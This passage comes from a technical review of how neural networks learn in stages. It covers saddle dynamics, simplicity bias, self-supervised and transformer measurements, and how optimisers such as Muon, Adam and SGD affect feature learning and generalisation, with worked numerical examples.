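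For networks that do learn features, the leap gives the order of learning and the number of examples each stage needs, which the theorems on fixed training sets don't provide. That number depends on the input distribution as much as on the target. If each input equals +1 with probability ¾ instead of ½, its mean is ½, and the covariance of x₁x₂x₃ with x₁ rises from zero to 0.19, while its covariance with any irrelevant input stays at zero. The product is then correlated with each relevant input on its own, so gradient descent can detect these inputs at once, without a long search for all three together. Real inputs are rarely balanced and independent, so the exponents may not apply to them.

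## Measurements on trained networks

Photographs and text have no known list of modes or known leap, so the theorems can't predict the loss curve of a network trained on them. Researchers can still measure whether the complexity of what the network has learned rises during training, whether it rises in steps, and whether the network is near a saddle while the loss is flat.

### Simple functions first

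Networks can fit random labels, so they may also memorise real data one example at a time. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) tested this by training a fully connected network for one pass through the data, from 100 random starts. The paper reports the fraction of runs in which the network misclassified each of 1,000 examples. If all the examples were equally hard, these error rates would differ only by chance. With an average of 50 per cent, for instance, about 95 per cent of the examples would have error rates between 40 and 60 per cent.

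When the inputs were random noise, the error rates matched what chance would produce. On real data, the network got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. Arpit and colleagues infer that the easy examples share simple patterns, which the network reliably learns in its first pass.

"A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks" tracks complexity during training with the critical sample ratio, the share of examples for which some point within a small box around the input gets a different predicted class. A high ratio means that the decision boundaries run close to many examples. The ratio was much higher for a convolutional network trained on noise than for one trained on CIFAR-10, and the paper concludes that networks learn simple patterns before they memorise. A falling ratio does not necessarily mean that the learned function is becoming simpler. On the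 training examples, the ratio first rises and then falls because the loss keeps pushing the boundaries away from examples that the network already classifies correctly.

In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), Nakkiran and colleagues compared a network with simpler networks. They conjectured that there are increasingly complex functions g₁, g₂, … and times T₁, T₂, … such that gᵢ accounts for all the information the network's outputs carry about the labels until time Tᵢ. After that, the outputs carry more information than gᵢ but retain what gᵢ captures. They tested this on a two-class task built from CIFAR images, using three shallower convolutional networks as the simple functions. The results supported the conjecture, and the network retained what the simpler functions captured even when it began to overfit.

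The times Tᵢ depend on the choice of comparison models. Three comparison models give three times even if the network improves smoothly, and a fourth would add another. The experiment is therefore evidence about the order in which the network learns, but not about whether it learns in stages. Nakkiran and colleagues also concede that the right measure of complexity is unclear and may depend on the data, the architecture and even the initialisation.

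A different measure can even reverse the trend. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, cite measurements in which the complexity of a network's internal representation rises during training and then falls. They offer a theoretical reason why a network may need a richer representation to find a function than to express it. Their measure is the number R of linear dimensions needed to approximate all the hidden neurons' responses to a chosen accuracy. (They call it effective width, but it differs from the effective width used so far, which depends only on the function that the network computes.)

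Their example is a product of k inputs out of D, each +1 or −1. Once a network knows which inputs matter, about k neurons are enough to express the product. To detect these inputs from noisy gradients, with N fresh examples and non-negative starting weights, the network needs roughly

N · R ≈ D^(k−1),

ignoring constants and logarithms. For three inputs out of 1,000, the right-hand side is a million. A million examples are then enough for a representation with a handful of dimensions, which agrees with the estimate of Abbe and colleagues for online SGD. With only 10,000 examples, the neurons must start out spanning about 100 dimensions, although the finished network could manage with about three. The analysis concerns an idealised learner on an artificial target, so it isn't evidence about real data. But it does show that the function can become more complex while the representation becomes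 simpler.

### Steps in self-supervised learning

Clearer evidence for steps comes from self-supervised learning, which trains networks without labels. In a common version, the network learns to map two random crops of the same image to similar vectors, called embeddings, while keeping the embeddings of different images varied. In *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023) began by solving a linear model of one such method, Barlow Twins, which pushes the matrix C of correlations between the two embeddings towards the identity matrix.

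For a linear map W with d outputs, C = WΓWᵀ, where Γ describes how the two crops correlate. The weights multiply each other inside the loss, so the origin is a saddle even though the model has only one layer. From a small, aligned start, each eigenvalue λ of C follows

dλ/dt = 8μλ(1 − λ),

where μ is the matching eigenvalue of Γ. This is the logistic equation for a mode of a linear network, except that every eigenvalue ends at 1. The loss starts near d and falls by 1 each time the model learns another dimension. For general small starts, Simon and colleagues gave an informal derivation of the same result. It closely predicted a simulation with 500 pairs of crops, ten outputs and starting weights of about 10⁻⁷.

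They then trained ResNet-50, a deep convolutional network, on the STL-10 photograph collection using the methods Barlow Twins, SimCLR and VICReg. When they multiplied all the starting weights by about 0.1, the eigenvalues of the embeddings grew in clear steps. The hidden layers, which the theory doesn't cover, showed steps at the same times.

With standard starting weights, the steps were less clean but still visible. At any moment, most eigenvalues were either still small or fully grown, and more of them became fully grown as training went on. With Barlow Twins and VICReg, they seemed to do so a few at a time. Simon and colleagues did not immediately see steps with a fourth method, BYOL.

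These measurements are good evidence that a realistic network learns in steps, because they track individual dimensions instead of the total loss. The evidence for the proposed mechanism is weaker. Predictions based on the network's initial state agreed poorly with the learned embeddings. Predictions based on its state after training captured a little over half of the learned embedding space, compared with 2.5 per cent by chance, but that state is known only once training is over. The experiments also tracked eigenvalues, not gradients, so they don't establish that the ResNet was near a saddle between steps.

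### Rank growth in transformers

An attention head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine which positions it reads from, and the value and output matrices determine what it passes on. The theorem in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* covers heads in which all four are diagonal. The network then depends on these weights only through the query-key and value-output products, as in a diagonal linear network. If training starts from small weights and changes only the attention weights, each stage raises the rank of one product in one head by at most one.

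The theorem assumes that two coordinates never become active at the same time, and that the active weights settle at a strict local minimum in each stage. It also excludes cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification and language modelling, because the weights may never settle under this loss.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues checked these assumptions on a single diagonal head trained to imitate another. Stages were visible at α = 0.01 and became sharper as α fell to 10⁻³². At the smallest scale, they added noise to the active weights at random moments, mostly during plateaus, and training returned the weights to their old path. The active weights were therefore close to a local minimum, while a dormant weight was still growing and would later lower the loss. These observations are direct evidence of a saddle, but only in a toy model.

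Their measurements on full transformers involve none of these simplifications. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, with full weight matrices, cross-entropy, the Adam optimiser and the default starting weights. They tracked how the product of the key and query matrices changed from its starting value, and did the same for the product of the value and output matrices. For each change, they computed the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It rose gradually and stayed low. In a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, smaller starting weights made the increments clearer and the final rank lower.

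A gradual rise in the stable rank of the weight change is weak evidence for steps. The curves average over 8 or 12 heads per layer, which would blur any steps in individual heads. The same rise can occur without saddles. In a linear regression with two uncorrelated inputs of variance 4 and 1, and two outputs that must each copy a different input, the two relevant weights grow from zero as 1 − e⁻⁴ᵗ and 1 − e⁻ᵗ. The stable rank of the change rises smoothly from 1.06 to 2, although the loss is convex and so has no saddles.

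Measuring the weights themselves can give the opposite trend. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) tracks singular values in image, speech and language models, including Pythia, and describes the common pattern as a minimisation of effective rank. This is consistent with the results on GPT-2. A random 512 × 512 matrix has a stable rank of about 128. If training adds a single direction ten times as strong as the matrix's largest singular value, the stable rank of the sum is about 2.3, while the change itself has rank one. Yunis also reports that the leading singular vectors stabilise earlier than the rest, which fits the idea that networks learn strong directions first.

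Arithmetic tasks allow another kind of measurement, because the correct rule is known exactly. In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained four-layer transformers to find the greatest common divisor of two integers, and could fully describe their predictions from inputs and outputs alone. Describing a network's predictions this way throughout training can show which rules it has acquired and when, but not whether its weights were near a saddle between those acquisitions.

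### Varying the strength of feature learning

Another approach is to vary how rich the training is and see whether plateaus appear when the theory predicts them. Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, divided the network's output by a number γ. Training goes from lazy to rich as γ increases. In a ReLU network with L layers and no biases, dividing the output by γ has the same effect as multiplying every initial weight by γ^(−1/L), once the learning rate is adjusted to match, so a large γ is equivalent to a small initialisation scale.

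One study varied γ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ in fully connected, convolutional and residual networks and in vision transformers. The training images came from enlarged versions of MNIST and CIFAR and from TinyImageNet. At large γ, the loss showed a long plateau and then a drop, sometimes followed by further steps. With time rescaled, the early loss curves for different large values of γ looked very similar, as expected if training approaches a limit. When trained for long enough, networks with large γ matched or slightly exceeded the accuracy of those with γ = 1.

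The training time needed also agrees with the theory. The largest learning rate that kept training stable grew as γ^(2/L). To change the hidden layers noticeably within T steps, the learning rate had to be at least of order γ/T. Both conditions can hold only if

T > γ^(1−2/L), up to a constant.

With α = γ^(−1/L), this means that T must exceed about α^(−(L−2)), the escape time that Rawal and DeWeese derived for networks with L small layers. With four layers, raising γ from 1 to 10⁵ multiplies the number of steps needed by about 300. Atanasov and colleagues found boundaries of this form for a fully connected network on MNIST images and a convolutional network on CIFAR images, so escape from the origin is a plausible explanation for at least the first plateau in these networks.

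They also observed early alignment. During the plateau, the network's kernel, which describes how its outputs respond to small changes in the weights, became better suited to the task before the loss changed. They describe the network as staying near a saddle then, but their main Hessian plots show the largest eigenvalues, which don't indicate whether the loss curves downwards in any direction.

### What a loss curve can reveal

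A loss curve can look smooth even when a network learns in many steps, because each step may be tiny. The Barlow Twins network of Simon and colleagues had 512 embedding dimensions. In their linear model, learning one dimension removes about 0.2 per cent of the initial loss, and the noise of random batches can easily hide a drop that small. The steps can blur further when they overlap, as they do in linear networks with many similar modes. For networks with standard starting weights, Simon and colleagues mention visible steps in the loss curve only for SimCLR.

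A sudden drop is also hard to interpret. Under gradient flow, the loss falls at the rate ‖∇L‖², and this rate changes according to

d‖∇L‖²/dt = −2 ∇Lᵀ H ∇L,

where H is the Hessian. If the loss falls faster and faster, the right-hand side must be positive, so the loss surface curves downwards along the gradient. This rules out a convex loss, but it doesn't prove that there was a point of zero gradient nearby. A long, gentle slope that ends in a steep one produces the same curve.

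In practical training, a change in the learning rate can also cause a drop in the loss on its own. With a learning rate slightly too large for lazy training, Atanasov and colleagues saw the loss shoot up and then fall again, a known effect called a catapult. A plateau and drop can also appear because plots of long training runs often use a logarithmic time axis. On such an axis, even the simple decay e⁻ᵗ looks like a plateau followed by a drop. It falls by about 10 per cent between t = 0.001 and t = 0.1, and then by 94 per cent of what remains between t = 0.1 and t = 3.

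### Initial scales in theory and practice

The experiments above started from very different scales.

| Experiment | Starting weights | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal linear network, Pesme and Flammarion | α = 10⁻¹²⁰ | Close match to the jump process |
| Diagonal attention head, *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* | α from 0.1 to 10⁻³² | Some stages at 0.01, sharper ones below |
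| Linear embedding model, Simon and colleagues | 10⁻⁷ | Clear steps |
| ResNet-50, Simon and colleagues | 0.087 to 0.133 times the standard size | Clear steps |
| Deep networks with γ up to 10⁵, Atanasov and colleagues | With four layers, equivalent to 0.06 times the size at γ = 1 | A plateau and a drop, sometimes more steps |
| Vision transformers and GPT-2, *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* | Standard | Gradual growth in stable rank |

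With standard initialization, each weight in a layer of width 1,000 is typically about 0.03, and the whole weight matrix has a norm of about 32. Each neuron adds up 1,000 inputs, so the signal keeps roughly its size from layer to layer. The analysis of the origin in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* guarantees a small output only if the norm of all the weights together is well below √L, where L is the number of layers. For four layers, √L is 2, so ordinary training starts well outside the region that the theory describes.

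The gap between 0.1 and 10⁻³² matters less than it appears to, because the effect of small weights compounds with depth. Shrinking every weight in a four-layer ReLU network by a factor of 10 shrinks the output by a factor of 10,000. This may partly explain why a modest reduction was enough for ResNet-50, although its normalisation layers and skip connections complicate the calculation.

Deep networks can't be trained close to the limit α → 0, even with more computing power. Diagonal networks can start from a scale of 10⁻¹²⁰ because their waiting time grows only logarithmically as the initial scale shrinks, but a network with four small layers starting at 10⁻³² would need about 10⁶⁴ units of time. A theory of stages in deep networks therefore has to work at moderate scales, where the stages overlap.

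There is reasonably firm evidence that networks trained on images tend to learn simpler functions before more complex ones, but the other two questions are less settled. Whether networks learn in steps depends on the task, the starting weights and the quantity measured, and the best evidence for steps comes from self-supervised ResNets. Whether realistic networks are near saddles during their plateaus remains unknown.

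## Experiments that change the optimiser

Measurements on trained networks can show that stages and a preference for simple functions occur together, but not that one causes the other. A more direct test is to remove the stages and see whether the preference weakens. An optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, can remove the stages if it moves past saddles without slowing down. Most experiments of this kind use Muon. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as nearly twice as fast as older optimisers and already in use for large language models.

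### How Muon avoids the saddles

Gradient descent is slow near a saddle because the gradient there is small. Muon discards the size of the gradient. For each weight matrix, it adds the new gradient to a decaying sum of earlier ones (momentum), takes the singular value decomposition of the result, and sets every nonzero singular value to one. The weights then move by the learning rate times this matrix. An exact decomposition at every step would take too much computation, so Muon approximates the result with a few iterations of the Newton–Schulz method. Theorists usually study spectral gradient descent, a simplified version with an exact decomposition and no momentum.

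Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared the spectral method with gradient flow on two-layer linear networks, using a result they credit to Vasudeva and colleagues. The inputs are whitened, and the weights start aligned and close to zero. Under gradient flow, a mode of strength s takes time proportional to 1/s to learn. Under the spectral method, the two factors of every unfinished mode grow at the same constant speed, so their product is t² at time t until it reaches s at time √s. The starting size of the weights hardly affects this time as long as it is small.

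If two modes have target strengths 4 and 1, both have grown to 1 at time 1, so the weak mode is complete and the strong one is at 25 per cent of its target. The strong mode finishes at time 2. The loss falls from 8.5 to 4.5 at time 1 and to zero at time 2, without a plateau. So the spectral method removes the waiting and reverses the order in which the modes finish.

Dragutinović and colleagues proved a similar result for attention heads in a linear model, which has no softmax and learns to do regression on examples in its input. Each head learns one direction, whose variance is λ. From a small starting size ε, gradient flow activates that head after a time of about 1/(λ²ε). The spectral method grows all heads at once and, for long inputs, learns each direction in a time of about λ^(−1/3). For variances of 8 and 1, the waits under gradient flow differ by a factor of 64, while the spectral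 learning times differ by a factor of 2. The proof assumes that each head starts out aligned with its own direction. Under gradient flow, small heads turn towards the strongest direction without this assumption, but under the spectral method they don't, so the assumption is more restrictive for the spectral method.

### Three tests of what the network learns

Dragutinović and colleagues then ran three small experiments to see whether losing the stages affects generalisation.

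The first experiment added one bright pixel to each MNIST training image, at a position that depended on the digit, so a network could classify the images by the digit's shape or the pixel's position. It trained a small convolutional network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and with Muon, then tested it on images without the pixel and on images where the pixel was in the position for a different digit.

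The network trained with SGD relied on the digit shapes alone for much longer than the network trained with Muon. At the end of training, on images where the pixel and shape disagreed, the SGD network followed the shape more often, while the Muon network followed the pixel more often. At the default pixel intensity of 1, SGD also reached a higher peak accuracy on images without the pixel, but Muon's peak was higher when the pixel was made brighter.

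Dragutinović and colleagues explain the reversal by the order in which the optimisers learn features. SGD learns the stronger feature first, which helps if that feature is the digit and hurts if it is the pixel. Muon learns both together, so it does worse than SGD when the digit is stronger and better when the pixel is. This would also account for a seemingly contradictory result from Vasudeva and colleagues, who found that Muon learned fastest on data where 99 per cent of the examples contained a dominant misleading cue.

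The linear theory predicts a difference between the optimisers during training but not the difference that Dragutinović and colleagues saw at the end, because in a linear network with whitened inputs both optimisers end at the same matrix. The peak accuracies overstate what either optimiser would achieve in practice, because knowing when to stop requires test images without the pixel.

The second experiment was a routing task with seven input domains and seven output domains, a toy version of handling text, images and sound in one model. Each input domain represented the numbers 1 to 4 with its own four perpendicular vectors. The network had a separate linear encoder for each input domain, a separate linear decoder for each output domain, and one 64 × 64 layer shared by all of them. The correct output for a number was the same in every domain. The network was trained on only 14 of the 49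 combinations of input and output domain.

SGD and spectral gradient descent both fitted the 14 training combinations perfectly. The network trained with SGD also gave the right outputs for the 35 unseen combinations, and its shared layer had a rank of about 4, the smallest that can solve the task. The network trained with spectral gradient descent failed on them, and its shared layer had a much higher effective rank.

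The proposed explanation is that a representation that serves every combination gets a gradient from all of them, so under gradient descent it grows faster than representations that serve only one. Setting all singular values to one removes this advantage. This is the clearest of the three results, because both networks reached the same training loss but only one had learned the common structure.

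The third experiment used a transformer with two layers and two attention heads per layer. Each training sequence moved around a circle of eight numbers in steps of a fixed size. With steps of 3, for example, a sequence runs 1, 4, 7, 2, 5, 8, 3, 6 and then repeats. The model was trained on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, then tested on continuing sequences with steps of −2. When trained with SGD, it continued these almost as well as sequences with steps of 2, and it relied more on one head than the other. When trained with Muon, it used both heads about equally and did poorly on the new step. This matches the theory of heads growing together, though the experiment tested only one held-out step size in a very small model.

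### Small batches restore the order

In practice, each update uses a small random batch of examples, so the gradient is noisy. Jacobs and Burkholz argue that this noise restores sequential learning under Muon.

For a mode of strength λ that has grown to θ, spectral gradient descent without noise depends only on the sign of λ − θ. With noise ξ, it depends on the sign of λ − θ + ξ. Suppose that two modes are still 4 and 1 short of their final strengths, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 10. The sign is then right 66 per cent of the time for the first mode and 54 per cent for the second. On average, the updates are 0.31 and 0.08, which is almost the ratio of 4 to 1 that gradient descent would give. In general, for Gaussian noise with variance σ²L, where L is the loss, the average is

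erf((λ − θ)/√(2σ²L)).

This is a smoothed sign function. It is close to ±1 when the gap is large compared with the noise, and proportional to the gap when the noise is large. For strong noise and a suitable clock, each mode then follows

dθ/dt = √θ(λ − θ).

Gradient flow has θ in place of √θ, and the difference matters for small modes. Solving the equations for modes of strength 4 and 1 that start near zero gives the following.

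| Training method | Weak mode's time to half height, divided by the strong mode's | Weak mode when the strong one is at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow from θ₀ = 0.000001 | 3.6 | 0.008% |
| Spectral method without noise | 0.5 | 100% |
| Spectral method with strong noise | 2 | 52% |

With the noise, the strong mode is again learned first, but the two modes still grow largely at the same time, and making the starting weights smaller doesn't separate them. So for two layers, the theory predicts that the order of learning returns but the plateaus don't. With L layers, the √θ term becomes θ^(1−1/L), and the equation approaches the gradient-flow equation as L grows.

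Jacobs and Burkholz saw much clearer delays in a simulation of a two-layer linear network trained without momentum on a 10 × 10 target of rank five. The five directions grew together when each update used the full data set, but one after another when each update used a single example. Jacobs and Burkholz suggest that their formula misses these delays because it spreads the noise evenly over all directions, while the gradient noise from a small batch has low rank.

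In the routing task, spectral gradient descent still failed to find the shared solution when its gradients were noisy because each update used one random example from each of the 14 training combinations. The amount of noise needed, and whether restoring the order also restores generalisation, therefore seem to depend on the task.

### Batch size and rank in larger models

Jacobs and Burkholz also trained DeiT-small, a vision transformer, on ImageNet with Muon and batches of 256 to 6,144 images. They measured the effective rank of the trained weights, which is roughly the number of directions a matrix uses. It is calculated as the exponential of the entropy of the normalised singular values. Smaller batches gave a lower effective rank at every learning rate they tried. For the product of the query and key matrices, the effective rank rose by about 42 per cent from the smallest batch to the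 largest. Larger batches also tended to lower validation accuracy.

The effect was far smaller in a Llama language model with 162 million parameters, trained on 3.2 billion tokens of web text.

| Batch size | Total effective rank, fixed learning rate | Total effective rank, learning rate scaled with batch size | Validation accuracy, fixed | Validation accuracy, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 42,928 | 42,928 | 40.79% | 40.79% |
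| 512 | 43,040 | 42,952 | 40.48% | 40.71% |
| 1,024 | 43,182 | 43,048 | 40.18% | 40.78% |

The rank rose by 0.59 per cent from the smallest batch to the largest with a fixed learning rate, and by 0.28 per cent with a scaled one. These differences are larger than the variation between the three random starts, but too small to suggest a substantially simpler model. Accuracy hardly changed with the scaled learning rate.

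The number of updates could also explain the difference. Every Llama run used the same number of tokens, so the model with the largest batch made only a quarter as many updates. Random starting matrices have a high effective rank, and fewer updates may leave more of it in place. Scaling the learning rate, which compensates for some of the missing updates, roughly halved the difference. These measurements compare ranks at the end of training, but testing the proposed mechanism would require tracking the order in which singular directions grow during training.

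### Muon, Adam and SGD on natural data

Ruan and colleagues found that Muon did well on natural data, which suggests that skipping the stages doesn't always lead to worse features. They trained ResNet-18 (a convolutional network) and ViT-S (a vision transformer) on ImageNet, and two sizes of GPT-2 on web text. They used the same architecture, data and training budget for every optimiser, and tuned the learning rate separately for each.

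On images with added noise, blur and other corruptions, Muon had the highest average accuracy for both architectures, although with ResNet-18 it was slightly behind SGD on blurred and digitally distorted images. The GPT-2 models trained with Muon were also more robust to typing errors than those trained with Adam. To test transfer, Ruan and colleagues froze the image models and trained a linear classifier on their features for each of four new tasks. Muon matched or beat both other optimisers in all eight combinations of model and task. Language models trained with Muon also did better after fine-tuning on three sets of instructions.

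These results are compatible with the routing experiment because they measure something else. Recognising a blurred image is easier if the network has learned many separate cues, and a new classification task may need features that were unimportant in the old one. Learning many features at once plausibly helps in both cases, but plausibly hurts in the routing task, where the network had to find the one rule behind many examples.

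Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Without the averaging, only the sign of each gradient entry would remain. Like Muon, Adam therefore discards much of the information about gradient size and should spend less time near saddles. In ViT-S, however, the effective rank of the hidden features, averaged over layers, was 1.86 with Adam, 3.39 with SGD and 6.88 with Muon. This suggests that spending less time near saddles is not enough on its own to make features more diverse.

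The comparison between Adam and SGD also depends on the setting. Dragutinović and colleagues cite *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva et al., 2025) among works claiming that SGD's simplicity bias makes networks rely more on misleading cues than they do under Adam. In their own digit experiment, SGD could outperform both Adam and Muon. Ruan and colleagues found SGD better than Adam on the convolutional network and worse on the vision transformer. They left SGD out of the language experiments because it doesn't train GPT-style models effectively, so these models have no good baseline with ordinary gradient descent.

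### Plateaus that come from the step size

Muon can also produce its own plateaus. Kumar (2026), in *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, studied exact Muon updates on the full data set without momentum, which he calls polar updates. Every nonzero singular value of the update is one, so the step length does not shrink with the gradient. Near a minimum, the weights repeatedly overshoot and step back.

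The simplest case is a loss of z₁² + 0.01z₂² with steps of fixed length 0.3. The first coordinate can end up jumping between 0.15 and −0.15, which keeps the loss at about 0.0225. The second coordinate then shrinks by about 2 per cent per step, but if it starts at 0.3, it contributes only 0.0009 to the loss, so its progress barely changes the total. This loss is convex and has no saddle, and ordinary gradient descent with a small enough step would reach zero.

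Kumar found the same pattern in networks with one hidden layer trained to imitate a teacher network. He tracked the input directions to which the network's output was most sensitive. In all 33 configurations, these directions either matched the teacher's or were still turning towards them while the loss oscillated for thousands of steps. But in three configurations where the teacher had at least 16 directions, the alignment of the worst-matched direction ended below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

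Kumar proved that features can form before the loss drops substantially in an infinitely wide ReLU network with small, fixed output weights. Under conditions on the dimension and the starting weights, the network's most important input directions span exactly the same space as the teacher's while the loss is still within 1 per cent of its initial value. Directions also settle before the loss changes in early alignment, but the cause here is different. The small output weights keep the network's output small until the hidden weights have grown. The usual saddle at the origin comes from the product of two trainable layers, so it doesn't arise here because the output weights don't train.

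This effect may be rare in practical training. In deep networks, the momentum settings Kumar tried and Muon's standard Newton–Schulz approximation both disrupted the pattern of features improving while the loss stayed flat. Still, a plateau under Muon is even weaker evidence of a nearby saddle than a plateau under gradient descent.

### Separating the stages from the optimiser

Changing the optimiser changes more than the stages of learning. Ruan and colleagues, for example, study a classifier with a single weight matrix that starts at zero. They prove that Muon separates the classes by a larger margin than gradient descent at the same training loss, except when that loss is extremely small. Muon also gives features of higher effective rank. The loss in this model is convex, so there are no saddles for Muon to skip. The difference comes entirely from how Muon balances the directions of its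 updates.

The optimiser also affects which solution training reaches, even when the order of learning is similar. Jacobs and Burkholz show this for diagonal linear networks with two weights per coefficient. From small, balanced weights, sign descent with strong noise (the diagonal version of noisy Muon) minimises the sum of |βᵢ|^(3/2) instead of the l1 norm. In the earlier example with input (1, 2) and target 2, it ends near (0.22, 0.89) and uses both features, while gradient flow uses only the second. With L weights per coefficient, the exponent is 1 + 1/L, so the difference shrinks with depth. With 20 weights per coefficient, the noisy method recovered a sparse target that full-batch sign descent missed.

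A cleaner test would keep the optimiser fixed and change only the stages. Dragutinović and colleagues came closer to this by giving Muon a curriculum. Controlling which weights learned first helped the network find shared structure, but changing the order of the training data did not. This is more direct evidence that sequential learning itself matters, although it comes from small artificial tasks. The reverse test would keep SGD but start the routing network from larger weights, so that it skips the saddles. If it still found the shared solution, the stages could not be why SGD generalised there.

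## Does learning in stages improve generalisation?

A network generalises if it does well on new examples, not only on those it was trained on. The argument that learning in stages improves generalisation has four steps, each with its own kind of evidence.

1. Small initial weights make a network learn in stages. Theorems establish this for simplified networks, and measurements show steps in some realistic ones.
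2. Each stage adds only the complexity that the data require. This is a theorem for well-measured low-rank matrices, but diagonal networks can activate a nearly useless feature first, and chance can decide the order in tensor models.
3. Training therefore ends at a simple function, or someone can stop it at one. The evidence consists of theorems about end points, such as the smallest l1 norm in diagonal networks.
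4. A simple function does well on new data if the target is simple too. This comes from statistics and doesn't depend on how anyone found the function.

The third step is the least secure, because a network can add complexity slowly and still end up with more than it needs.

### Fewer examples for a sparse target

In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) gave an early, clear case in which small initial weights improve generalisation. They studied diagonal linear networks with coefficients βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², where every weight starts at α. The target depends on only r of the d input features, the inputs are independent Gaussians, and the labels are slightly noisy.

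A very small α leads to the interpolator with the smallest l1 norm, and a large α to the one with the smallest l2 norm. For this target, the l1 solution generalises well from about r log d examples, while the l2 solution needs a number proportional to d.

The second figure arises because, without noise, the solution with the smallest sum of squares is the projection of the true coefficients onto the space spanned by the training inputs. With 500 random examples and 10,000 features, this projection keeps on average 5 per cent of the true coefficients' squared length, so the predictions miss about 95 per cent of the signal. If only five features matter, r log d is about 46, so 500 examples are plenty for the l1 solution.

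Woodworth and colleagues also measured the largest α that still gave a small error on new data. When the number of examples was close to the minimum for l1 recovery, α had to be extremely small, but slightly more examples allowed a much larger α. Deeper models can also use a larger α. With two weights per coefficient, getting close to the l1 solution can require an exponentially small α, but with three or more, a polynomially small α is enough. Because smaller initial weights also keep training near the origin for longer, Woodworth and colleagues recommend the largest α at which the model still generalises. They found that standard initialisations of deep nonlinear networks are right at the edge of the lazy regime, which fits this advice.

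The benefit depends on the target being sparse. If the true coefficients are independent draws from one Gaussian distribution and the labels contain no noise, no method, including training from small initial weights, has a lower expected error than the solution whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares.

The result also concerns only the end point of training. A standard l1 solver finds the same coefficients by linear programming, without plateaus. The experiment therefore shows that small initial weights can reduce the number of examples needed, but it doesn't show that the stages are responsible.

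### The order of learning and the final solution

Researchers use "simplicity bias" both for learning simple functions first and for ending at a simple function. The first doesn't imply the second. Suppose again that a linear network has whitened inputs and two modes of strength 4 and 1, but that only the strong mode is real and the weak one comes from noise in the training labels. The excess test loss is then half the squared distance between the matrix the network has learned and the strong mode alone. Solving the mode equations for three ways of training gives the following results.

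| Training method | Lowest excess test loss during training | Excess test loss at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow, two layers, θ₀ = 0.000001 | below 0.000001 | 0.5 |
| Gradient flow, one weight matrix starting at zero | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| Spectral gradient descent, two layers starting near zero | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two-layer network under gradient flow learns the real mode first, then stays on a long plateau before it learns the noise. Stopping training during the plateau gives an almost perfect solution. A single weight matrix learns both modes at the same relative speed, so stopping early hardly helps, and the spectral method finishes learning the noise before the real mode. But all three end at the same matrix, which includes the noise. In this example, learning in stages helps only if training stops in time, which usually requires a separate set of examples to check against.

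ReLU networks trained on orthogonal data behave the same way. The theorem of Town and colleagues requires the labels to be nonzero and produce no ties, but not to follow any rule, so a network trained on random labels also activates one neuron at a time and ends up fitting every label.

The order of learning can still affect the final solution if what the network learns first prevents it from learning the rest. This can improve generalisation or harm it.

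### When training stops before it fits the data

In the three-example problem described earlier, early alignment turned all the useful neurons in one direction and left the network unable to fit V-shaped data. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, show that the same effect can help when the labels are noisy. They use gradient flow to train a two-layer ReLU network without biases on labels y = β\*·x plus noise.

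While the network's output is negligible, a neuron with input weights w follows the vector D(w), which is the average of yx over all examples, counting those with negative w·x as zero. The theorem assumes that x and −x are equally likely. Since (β\*·x)x is the same for x and −x, and every neuron is active on exactly one of them, D(w) is close to ½Σβ\* for every neuron when there are enough examples, where Σ is the average of xxᵀ. The paper bounds the difference for all directions of w at once by a term of order √(d log n/n), where n is the number of examples and d the number of inputs.

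Neurons with positive output weights then all turn towards Σβ\*, and those with negative output weights turn the opposite way. Each group behaves like a single neuron from then on. The positive group fits the examples for which β\*·x is positive, the negative group fits the others, and training converges to

f(x) = max(0, β₊·x) − max(0, −β₋·x),

where β₊ and β₋ are the ordinary least-squares solutions for the two halves of the data. Both are estimates of the same β\*, so the function is almost linear.

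The theorem holds with high probability if n is at least of order d³ log d and the initial weights are small enough. It applies to networks of any width, including those with far more neurons than examples, which could fit the data exactly. Beyond a certain number of examples, which Boursier and Flammarion call the optimisation threshold, training no longer reaches an exact fit.

Failing to fit the training data exactly helps because an exact fit has to reproduce the noise. When the number of inputs d is fixed and the number of training examples n grows, the excess error of an interpolator typically stays above zero and can diverge, whereas that of least squares falls as d/n. The linear network above avoids learning the noise only if training is stopped early. The network here never reaches the stage in which it would fit the noise, however long it trains.

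The proof needs two artificial assumptions, that no input lies close to the plane β\*·x = 0 and that each output weight starts at least twice the norm of the neuron's input weights. The experiments drop both assumptions and use 10,000 neurons, five Gaussian inputs, noise of variance 0.09 and eight million steps of stochastic gradient descent.

| Number of examples | Fit to the training data | Neurons closely aligned with the least-squares solution | Test loss |
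|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Exact | 31% | Far above least squares |
| 5,000 | Not exact | 91% | Slightly above least squares |

The threshold was about 3,000 examples, a large number for five inputs. Above it, a few stray neurons still grew and fitted a few examples, which explains the small remaining difference from least squares.

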